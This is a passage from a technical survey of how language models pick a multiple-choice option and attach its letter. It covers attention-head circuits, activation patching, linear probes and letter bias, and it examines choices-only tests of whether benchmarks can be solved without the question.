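Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening line about a knowledgeable AI. The prompts in each pair also differed in length, so the heads probably don't simply encode a position such as "token 110".

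With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version performed worse than the full one but still recovered a third to a half of the loss. What it captures therefore applies partly to lists in general and partly to A, B, C and D specifically.

The geometry may explain why performance falls off gradually. With new labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter in those directions. Suppose, for example, the query matches label C with a score of 3 and each of the other labels with a score of −1. After the softmax, C receives 95% of the attention on the labels. If the query and all the keys shrink to 58% of their length, the scores become 1 and about −0.33, and C receives only 56%. The head still attends most to the right label, but it now copies a mixture of letters.

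Using digits as labels required a different prompt, because the tokenizer merges "(1)" into a single token, and the researchers had to accept several forms of each answer, including the written word. Chinchilla did badly with the labels 1 to 4 even without any patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In informal checks, the information needed to copy a digit was intact at the labels, but the heads hardly attended to it. Rosenthal and colleagues later found that, in models that process images, the choice of labels affects how reliably attention picks out an option.

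In a comment on co-author Neel Nanda's forum post about the study, a member of the team offered an explanation. If the second choice is always labeled B in training, training doesn't push the model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice". The model can use both features at once, and even a third, such as "two wrong answers came before this".

Lieberum and colleagues summarized their account of the correct letter heads in a few lines of pseudocode. It computes the item number of each label and, at the final token, the item number of the right answer. It then finds the label whose number matches best, reads the letter there, and raises that letter's logit. The researchers warn that "item number" is an approximate name, because the real quantity is weaker for random letters and weaker still for digits. They also doubt that such pseudocode can show how the heads would handle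 a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the study as an example of months of work that led to a partial explanation, which held less well after a slight change of format. The complaint about effort is fair, and Nanda himself called the project a "many month manual slog". The complaint about format is only partly right. Changing the separators or the opening line did no harm. The heads stopped working when digits replaced the letters, but the model itself also did badly there, so this is hardly a fault in the explanation. The results with random letters support the complaint better, because the three-dimensional description then recovers at most half of the loss.

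### Effects that disagree

The researchers also left unexplained why a component's direct effect was only a rough guide to its total effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but the researchers didn't test this. They also considered whether the difference could be an artefact of mixing activations from two prompts or of assuming that the RMS stays fixed.

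Strangely, when the inserted output came from a prompt whose right answer was B, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching in their output made B less competitive with the other letters. Effects also varied widely between prompts, and a component with a median total effect of zero could still matter on some of them. The researchers had considered dropping components with low total effects from their list, but kept them because of these results.

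They suspected backup behaviour, in which other components compensate for one that an experimenter has changed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect*. The model completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays, while the experimenters replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the original answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

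*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for single heads, especially in later layers of several models, and finds that it is also incomplete. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues describe would fit the idea that later layers weaken strong logits, but their experiments tested factual recall in a smaller model and don't explain the odd results with B.

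Patching all 45 components together in the larger Chinchilla is more reliable than patching them one at a time, because it also replaces many of the components that might otherwise compensate for a patched one.

### The part before the letter

The study explains little about how the model determines which option is correct. L24 H18 attends to the correct option, and Lieberum and colleagues speculated that its query is a compressed form of the question, which the head matches against a summary of each option. They did not test this.

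*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a handful of "decision heads" in four newer models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. These heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads. From the final token, they attend mainly to the line break after an option, where the vector already identifies that option, and copy its identity forward.

The experiments used passages that argue for a wrong answer. In one experiment, the passages described the wrong answer without naming it, and the researchers selected cases in which this had changed the model's choice. They then restored one head's original division of attention among the options, without changing the values it copied. In Llama 3 8B, doing this to head L17 H24 raised the probability of the right letter by an average of 51 percentage points.

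This is good evidence that such heads pass on a choice that depends on earlier computation. Sun and colleagues traced the change in attention to heads in shallower layers that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage. Their finding explains how a passage can redirect the choice, but not how a model retrieves what Marx wrote about religion when the prompt contains no such passage.

### What the circuit implies for a score

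Chinchilla's circuit suggests that Chinchilla chooses an option and names its letter in separate steps. The best evidence is that the model used largely the same components in the word-fragment test, which required no factual knowledge.

The binding probability b thus has some basis in the model's workings, but a single value is too simple, because single letter heads and specialised MLPs could make binding more reliable for one letter than for another. Queries and keys also match less well when the labels are unfamiliar, which suggests how changing the labels can lower b without changing what the model knows.

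The study can't show how many of Chinchilla's MMLU errors come from not knowing the answer and how many come from failing to link a known answer to its letter. The model's letter score of 68% covers all 57 subjects, with five solved examples in each prompt, whereas the circuit analysis used six favourable topics and no solved examples. The researchers also didn't report a separate analysis of the questions the model got wrong.

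In principle, one could check for each error whether the content gatherers attended to the right option while the correct letter heads attended to the wrong label. Many such cases would suggest that the letter score understates the model's knowledge. If the content gatherers also attended to the wrong option, the error probably arose before the naming step. Attention patterns alone wouldn't establish the cause, so the experimenter would also have to patch in the right query and see whether the answer changed. This requires access to the model's internals and a new search for the relevant heads in each model.

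## Where smaller models choose an option and attach its letter

Chinchilla's weights are private, so outside researchers cannot check its circuit or look for gaps in it. Later studies used open models, most with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to find where in the network and at which token a model chooses an option, and where that choice becomes a letter.

### When the answer reaches the final token

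Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the strongest model they had from each of three families: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used activation patching to replace the final token's residual stream, one layer at a time, with its value from a prompt that listed the same options in a different order.

In Olmo, which has 32 layers, replacing the final token's vector with the one from another prompt doesn't change the predicted letter on Colors at any layer before 24. At layer 24, the replacement makes the model output the other prompt's letter, and no later layer undoes the change. The earlier replacements may fail because the final token has not yet collected the answer, so later heads still read the options in the original prompt and override the inserted vector. Layer 24 also matters most on HellaSwag, where layers 22 and 23 have small effects. Patching the attention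 heads separately traced the effect at layer 24 to a single head.

Vocabulary projection points to later layers, with the right letter's logit rising most at layers 26 and 29. The information therefore seems to spend a few layers in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 account for most of the separation between the right letter and the others. In each layer, one to four of the 32 heads contribute noticeably to any answer letter, and some of these favour particular letters. Olmo's MLPs have about twice as many parameters as its attention heads, but they raise the logits of all four letters by similar amounts.

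The important layers differ between models but stay much the same across Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU, although Olmo is much more accurate on Colors than on the other two. Each model seems to produce the letter in the same way whatever the subject, at least for questions it answers correctly. But even when the base version of Olmo 7B answered correctly, the right letter's lead was smaller and more variable on the harder tests than on Colors. A small lead makes it easier for a preference for one letter to change the answer, which fits the earlier finding that models choose a preferred letter when they are uncertain.

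### Unfamiliar labels

This experiment cannot show whether the vector at layer 24 represents the correct option's letter, its position or both, because moving that option from first to second place also changes its letter from A to B.

Changing the labels helps to separate choosing an option from attaching its letter. With the labels Q/Z/R/X, the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen first give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though no option has those labels. The models then switch abruptly to the right label, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. The same happens with O/E/B/P. With the digits 1 to 4, A to D get almost no probability at any layer.

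Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from a prompt labelled A to D into one labelled 1 to 4, with the right option in the same place in both. The layer that mattered was 29 instead of 24. In a footnote, they suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label found there. This would also explain the stray letters. If second options are nearly always labelled B in training, a vector that encodes "second" will tend to make B more likely until a later layer retrieves the actual label.

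A model that switches late has few layers left to complete the switch. That might be why random letters cut the score of the smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B on Colors from 100% to 52%. This is a guess, because Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the switch in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only on questions it answered correctly.

### A place in the list

The idea of a position index comes from research on how models keep track of which things in a text belong together. If a prompt mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model has to work out which color goes with which shape from the prompt itself, because that information isn't in its training data. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark both members of a pair with matching vectors, called binding IDs. They observed this in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and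 LLaMA families.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these marks largely follow the order of mention, and introduced the term ordering ID for an item's place in that order. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' vectors lined up along one direction in the order the prompt mentioned them. Shifting the vector of Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, and shifting it two steps changed the answer to the map. Further steps sometimes repeated or skipped an object, because each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction.

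Mueller and colleagues tested whether models answer multiple-choice questions by finding the position of the right option and then looking up the label there. They patched activations from one prompt into another that differed in both the position of the right option and the labels. Suppose the right option is third in the original prompt, with the labels A to D, and second in the other prompt, with the labels E, Z, F and L. If the patch carries over the position, the model should answer B, the label of the second option in the original prompt. If it carries over the letter, the model should answer Z.

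The researchers patched either the whole residual stream vector or only part of it. To find the relevant part, they used distributed alignment search, which learns directions along which swapping the vector's components produces the expected answer. They allowed 16 directions for the position. The table shows how often swapping the position produced the expected label at each model's best layer.

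| Model | Colors, whole vector | Colors, learned directions | ARC Easy, whole vector | ARC Easy, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 93% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 91% | 72% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

These figures should be compared with a baseline of about a third, not zero. They average over three kinds of prompt pair, which differ only in position, only in labels, or in both. When only the labels differ, swapping the position should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch with no effect would always pass. It would fail on the other two kinds and score about a third overall. A patch that carried over only the letter would also score about a third, because it would give the expected answer only when both prompts use the same labels.

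All the results are far above that. A search trained to produce the expected answers may find directions that the model does not normally use, but this can't fully explain the results, at least for Qwen, because the whole vector scores 99% without any training.

In Gemma, researchers can isolate the correct option's position in the list in the middle layers, first at that option's label and then at the final token. As in Chinchilla, the vector at the label can encode the option's position but not whether the option is correct.

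Sixteen straight directions may also be too simple a description. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition built on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, found that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables of this kind. Their higher scores may not reflect a more accurate description, because a more flexible method can also fit patterns that play no part in the model's computation.

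*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) provides further evidence for a two-step lookup by comparing attention heads on simple pairing tasks. The output of one group of heads depended on the binding ID and hardly at all on which token carried it, while the output of another group also reflected the token itself. This is expected if some heads find the right pair and others retrieve its content.

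### A probe with the labels swapped

Most of these experiments intervene at the final token, so they could miss a choice the model makes earlier. Wong and colleagues looked at earlier tokens in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on 90% of the 2,365 four-option questions in their ARC Easy set and tested the probes on the rest.

One kind of probe uses the vector at the line break after an option to predict whether that option is right. Its accuracy is poor in early layers, improves through the middle of the network and stays high to the end. Without further training, the probe also picks out the right color on every Colors question, starting at layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen.

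Another probe predicts which of the four options is right from a single vector at a token after the last option. It succeeds in the middle layers at the line break that ends the list, before the model has processed the word "Answer", but only in late layers at the tokens of the answer prompt ("Answer", the colon and the opening bracket).

In ordinary prompts the third option is always C, so a probe that outputs C could be detecting either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels, left the texts in their original order and applied the same probe without retraining it. In the Marx question, the socialist revolution might still come third but have the label B. The probe should then output C, the class it learned for third options, if the vector encodes the position, and B if it encodes the letter.

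At the line break after the list, the probe still identified the position well in the middle layers, but it failed to identify the new letter at any layer. In the answer prompt, its accuracy for the letter rose to almost 100% in the late layers, while its accuracy for the position fell sharply. The probe can therefore decode the winning option's place in the list before it can decode the option's letter, which agrees with Mueller and colleagues' account and with the footnote about layers 24 and 29.

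The two models encode position somewhat differently. Shuffling the labels substantially rearranged the vectors at the label tokens in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama those vectors still followed the order of the list. Qwen3-8B seems to mix an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet, much as Chinchilla's correct letter heads did.

It is less clear that the probes detect the model's choice. Wong and colleagues define the probes' training labels as the correct options but elsewhere describe them as the options the model selects, and they do not mention removing questions the model got wrong. By their definition, these are knowledge probes rather than prediction probes. This matters little when a model answers nearly everything correctly, as it should on Colors. But on questions the model gets wrong, a probe that finds the correct option early has not detected an early commitment,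 because the model goes on to give a different answer.

### Editing what the probes find

To test whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues made an altered copy of each prompt in which the right option had swapped either its label or its text with another option. They ran the model on the altered prompt and replaced only the part of a vector that the probe reads, using its value from the original prompt. They measured the effect by how far the logit of the original answer letter returned to its original value:

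faithfulness = (patched logit − altered logit)/(original logit − altered logit)

A faithfulness of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the logit. Faithfulness was close to 0 both at the line break after the list, where the four-way probe had identified the winner, and at the word "Answer". It rose sharply at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, and in some cases exceeded 1.

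A probe can succeed wherever the information is present, even if no later component reads it from there. The final token can attend directly to each of the four options, so it does not need a summary at the end of the list, and the summary may be a by-product. The model may instead use the summary but also hold the same information elsewhere, so editing one copy would not be enough to change the answer. Or the edit may have missed the directions that matter, because a probe finds directions that predict well and the model may read different ones.

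Tokens before the final ones also affect the answer. Wong and colleagues also edited the line breaks after the individual options, changing only the direction that marks an option as right or wrong. When they transferred these marks between options with the same letter, faithfulness was 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama for the two kinds of altered prompt, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. So the early signals influence the answer as separate marks on the options rather than as a single record of the winner. This fits the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found, which attend from the final token to the line breaks after the options.

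When the researchers instead transferred the marks between options with the same text, faithfulness was close to zero or negative. They took this contrast as a sign that the mark is linked to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the right text is right in both prompts, so transferring its mark changes almost nothing. Matching by letter puts the "right" mark on an option that is wrong in the altered prompt, and the model then chooses that option.

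Better evidence about letters comes from replacing the whole vector at these line breaks. In the prompts with swapped labels, each option's text keeps its place and only its letter changes. Inserting the original vector after the same text largely restored the original letter, with a faithfulness of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. The text and its position are the same in both runs, so the vector must also carry something about the option's letter, and the model must use it. If so, part of the binding happens as the model processes each option, and the winner's letter reaches the final token later.

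The results for Llama are not entirely consistent, which qualifies this reading. In the prompts with swapped texts, replacing the whole vectors of options with the same letter gave a faithfulness of only 0.18, while editing the single direction gave 0.75. Wong and colleagues suggest that replacing the whole vector creates a clash with the surrounding text. If that is right, whole-vector results in this model partly reflect how well the inserted vector fits its new context.

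### GPT-2's preference for A

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) studied the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which often answer A regardless of the question. On questions from the harder part of ARC whose right answer was not A, the models chose A between 55% and 98% of the time. The rate varied widely between tests. The largest model chose A on 17% of the questions in a three-option logic test and on 98% in a test of comparing years. The models also favored A when the options were random characters or words, so the bias does not require plausible options.

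Li and Gao traced much of the preference for A to a few places in the late MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the prompt determines only the weights. In the 774-million-parameter model, one such vector in layer 34 mainly makes tokens such as "A" and "An" more likely. A vector in layer 20 of the 355-million-parameter model makes "a", "an" and "another" more likely. The preference for A may therefore come partly from the word "a", one of the most common in English, and have little to do with multiple-choice questions. A few attention heads add to the bias by attending more to label A than to the right label. The last one or two layers favour the right letter, but not by enough to overcome the bias from earlier layers.

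To remove the bias, Li and Gao edited these vectors by subtracting the unembedding vector of A and adding eight times that of the correct letter. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on several tests, but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 could already identify the right answers. A was never the right answer on these tests, so any shift away from it could only help. If the added letter was chosen separately for each question, the edit also supplied the answer. Using the same edit for every question could hardly produce 100% accuracy on a test whose right answers are split evenly among B, C and D, unless the model could already identify most of them. GPT-2 Small did no better than guessing on Colors, so it has little binding ability for the bias to mask.

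### How far this matches Chinchilla

All these studies support the broad finding from Chinchilla that choosing an option and naming its letter are partly separate, and that a few attention heads do most of the naming. The position index that Mueller and colleagues found is similar to the "item number" that Lieberum and colleagues proposed.

The role of MLPs differs between models. Chinchilla's circuit includes 13 MLPs, most of which favour one or two letters, whereas Olmo's MLPs hardly distinguish between letters. GPT-2 has letter-specific MLP vectors, but Li and Gao studied the ones that push the model towards a wrong answer. Models may also retrieve the letter by more than one route. Chinchilla's correct letter heads read it from the label itself, whereas Wong and colleagues' whole-vector results suggest that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B also carry it forward to the end of the option's text.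 A model could use both routes, which would make naming more reliable but harder to detect with single patches.

The evidence is narrow. The Colors prompts state the answer, and ARC Easy covers grade-school science. Wiegreffe and colleagues included 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, but, like Mueller and colleagues, they analysed only correct answers. Neither study can therefore show how often a model picks the right option and then names the wrong letter. No circuit yet supplies a value for the binding probability b in the accuracy formula, so it still has to be estimated from behaviour.

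### Longer lists, larger models and reasoning

A position index may work less well in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asked who loves pie. With 20 such statements, position determined Gemma 2 2B's answers near the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the other answers there were neighbouring items.

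The models made up for this in two ways. They could look for the item paired with the word in the question, or follow a direct pointer to the answer. The first method fails for a question like "Who loves pie?" because the name "Ann" comes before "pie", and a model can't copy information back to an earlier token. A label also comes before its option's text, so the model probably finds it by position or a direct pointer. Position is probably reliable enough for four options, but the ten options of MMLU-Pro could be harder. These experiments didn't test lettered answers; they used names, foods and boxes.

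For much larger models, there is evidence about when an answer becomes decodable, but not about how the model attaches a letter to it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, which both reason at length before answering. Its probes predict the model's final letter from part of its reasoning. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probes often succeeded near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could predict the answer from the written text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and rose gradually during the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance throughout, so the researchers used probes that combine information from many tokens.

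These probes predict the model's own choice, which avoids the ambiguity in Wong and colleagues' training labels. But they do not distinguish an option's position from its letter, because the researchers did not shuffle the labels. Also, when a model reasons through several options, it names them one after another, so a probe may detect the option the model is about to mention rather than its final choice.

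Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training separate probes for the next option mentioned and for the final answer. In one experiment, they applied both probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option in a synthetic reasoning task. The next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%. The model still went on to answer all of these questions correctly.

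In a second experiment, however, which used 467 MMLU questions and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next mention. This makes it more plausible that Boppana and colleagues' probes detect a real early preference on MMLU. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two experiments, so they could not tell which change reversed the result. They also tried to test the signals by intervention, but these attempts failed the researchers' own checks.

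Neither study repeats the label-shuffling test or the patching experiments on a reasoning model. Such a test would have to examine the point in the reasoning where the model first attaches a letter to its chosen option. Once the written reasoning names the letter, the model can copy it, so patching the final token would mostly reveal that copying.

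## Testing whether the answer depends on the question or only on the options

The circuit studies mostly trace how a model gets from an option it has already picked to the letter it outputs. They provide less evidence about what the model based its choice on. If the wording of the options reveals the right one, a model could match each option to its letter perfectly and score far above 25% without using the question.

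### Removing the question

A simple test is to delete the question and ask the model to pick a letter from the options alone. Its score is called choices-only accuracy. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test in *Artifacts or Abduction* on four open models, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B. They used MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC, and began each prompt with 5 to 25 solved examples that also lacked questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

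To test whether memorised answers were the cause, the researchers restored the question and removed everything that distinguished the options, for instance by leaving four letters with no text. A model could then succeed only by remembering the letter. The models hardly ever beat the baseline, so remembered letters are an unlikely explanation, though a model could still remember the text of a right answer. The researchers also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of their success came from comparing the options.

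Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve newer models the same test, without solved examples. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. All twelve models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, got 55.7% on ARC. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs and full-prompt accuracy in at least 25. When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly.

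The two scores are most useful when compared. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so their scores with the question could have come entirely from the options. With reasoning, the gap widened noticeably.

A choices-only score above chance doesn't always mean that the options give something away. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on 8,128 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, which on so many items is well beyond sampling error. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculates what a model's letter habit would earn by itself:

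habit score = Σ q_j g_j

Here q_j is the share of the model's answers that are letter j, and g_j is the share of questions whose correct answer is j. Llama's habit score is 28.7%, so the content of the options added about half a point to its score. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% against a habit score of 25.0%, and nearly all of that difference must come from the content.

The evaluator can also put the right option in each of the four positions and average the results, which cancels the letter preference just as it does on Colors. On 400 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Its average was about 36%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it strongly preferred late positions but also used some information from the options.

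### Training a classifier on the options

Prompting measures how much a particular model can infer from the options, which may be less than they contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column shows their results after the correction for guessing.

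| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the image nor the question.

These figures describe the benchmarks, and a model under evaluation may score much lower. Qwen3-4B itself got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers prompted it without training it first. A classifier trained on a benchmark's own items can learn patterns in how the wrong options were written. These patterns may be especially strong when a language model wrote the options, as GPT-4 Turbo did for the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. A probe trained on hidden states can learn the same patterns, so it needs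 its own choices-only control. Chandak and colleagues conclude that evaluators should leave the options out and compare free-form replies with a reference answer.

Removing faulty items from a benchmark may not make it harder to answer from the options alone. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to exclude faulty items. Without the questions, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scores higher.

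Ovcharov ran into the same problem with the judges' exam, which originally had 11,990 usable questions. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed those it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, while most of the other models stayed close to their habit scores. Such a filter removes the clues that one model can use, but a stronger model may find others. An evaluator therefore has to measure choices-only accuracy on the model whose score is in dispute, even if the benchmark has already been filtered.

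Choices-only accuracy also depends on the form of the options. In the four-option questions of LEXam, another law benchmark, the options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". These options mean nothing without the question, and Ovcharov found that accuracy fell to chance when models saw only the options.

### What a right answer without the question means

Chandak and colleagues treat high choices-only accuracy as a flaw in the format, because the score then no longer shows that a model can answer the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger object that some ways of picking the right option without seeing the question use the skills the test is meant to measure.

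One of Ovcharov's example questions asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "various everyday transactions". Ukraine's civil code uses the word "minor", so someone who knows the code well could recognise the right phrase without seeing the question. That takes legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the person can apply the law to the case described. Whether the answer should earn the point depends on whether the test is supposed to measure knowledge of the law or the ability to apply it.

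To find out how models succeed without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B produced on ARC. Some of it relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, pointed out a pattern or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning in 83% of cases where the model then chose the right option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

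The gap is very large, but it doesn't prove that guessing the question led the model to the answer. A model could pick an option because of a surface cue and then make up a question to suit it. A question made up for the right option will resemble the original more than one made up for a wrong option, so the same gap could appear. The researchers also could not rule out that a model had seen the item in training, although none of the guesses reproduced the original wording.

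The reasoning passed several checks. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had chosen. When the researchers planted oddities among the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, the models always mentioned them or changed their choice. These checks make it less likely that the reasoning leaves out something obvious, but they can't show whether a model guessed the question before it chose an option.

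Changing the suspected cue is a better test. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini switched to the glass bottle as the new odd one out. Its choice depended on the surface cue, at least for this item.

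*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic check for individual items. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool takes their majority vote and flags an item as having a shortcut if the models find the right option but their guessed question doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the items without the question, but the tool flagged only 6%. It flagged 31% of the items in HellaSwag and 12% in MMLU.

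The low figure for TruthfulQA may be too low. The same study found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that remembers an item could also recall its question, which the tool would count as a successful inference. Luck can make the figures too high. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right on about 16% of the items, so much of the 12% for MMLU could be luck. The tool also relies on a language model to compare the questions, and the best model tested as a judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they labelled.

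The flagged items seem to matter little for comparing models. When the researchers removed them from all twelve benchmarks, the ranking of ten models did not change. The models averaged 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest. If they often used shortcuts when given the question, we would expect them to score higher on the flagged items, although those items may be harder for other reasons.

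### Solvable without the question, but solved with it

A model that can find an answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Choices-only accuracy shows that an item can be solved from the options, but not how the model solved it on the full prompt.

If a model's accuracy is F with the question and B with only the choices, it gets at least F − B of the items right with the question and wrong without it. On 400 of the judges' questions, GPT-5.6 scored 95.7% with the question and 52.4% without it, so the question turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 43% of the items. On most of the others, the model was right both times, and the scores don't show what it relied on. For this reason, *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) warns against subtracting one score from the other to estimate performance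 without shortcuts.

The same argument arose earlier in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers could often give the right label from the hypothesis alone, and many researchers took this as a sign that models given both ignored the premise. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a classifier could label without the context and edited the context so that the right label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even where the rest of the input strongly suggested the old label.

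That study used one small model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger's general lesson holds, but each benchmark needs to be tested separately.

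Balepur and Rudinger adapted the idea to multiple-choice questions. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions whose right answers could serve as each other's wrong options. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, for example "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right. The search produced 820 questions.

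The researchers ranked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 by their accuracy on the original benchmarks and again by their accuracy on the pairs. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples (1 means an identical order and 0 no relation). No model fell far, so none seems to have ranked where it did mainly because of the options. But a weakness that all the models share equally wouldn't affect the ranking. Accuracy on the pairs is more informative about a single model's capability. Suppose a model answers correctly from the question on a share u of the items and chooses from the options alone on the rest. Its accuracy a on the pairs is then u + (1 − u)/2, so u = 2a − 1, and an accuracy of 90% implies that it used the question successfully on 80% of the items.

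### When two tests disagree

For a single item, the simplest measure of the question's contribution is the change in the right letter's log-probability when the evaluator removes the question:

Δ = log P(right letter | question, options) − log P(right letter | options)

This resembles the PMI score, except that the options stay in both prompts. An invented example shows how the measure can mislead. The question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the options are (A) carbon dioxide, (B) helium, (C) neon, and (D) argon. Carbon dioxide stands out because the other three are noble gases. For the swap test, the evaluator keeps the options and asks which gas makes party balloons rise.

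| Prompt | A, carbon dioxide | B, helium | C, neon | D, argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis question | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| No question | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Balloon question | 2% | 95% | 2% | 1% |

Swapping the question for another reduces the probability of A from 97% to 2% and makes the model choose helium, so the question matters a great deal. Removing the question instead changes the log-probability of A by only ln(0.97/0.90), or about 0.07, which on its own would suggest that the question hardly matters.

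Both results are correct. The model can produce the answer from the options alone, and it follows the question when the two conflict. The swap doesn't prove that the model worked out the original answer from the photosynthesis question. The model may choose the odd one out by default and choose a different option only when the question clearly has a different answer.

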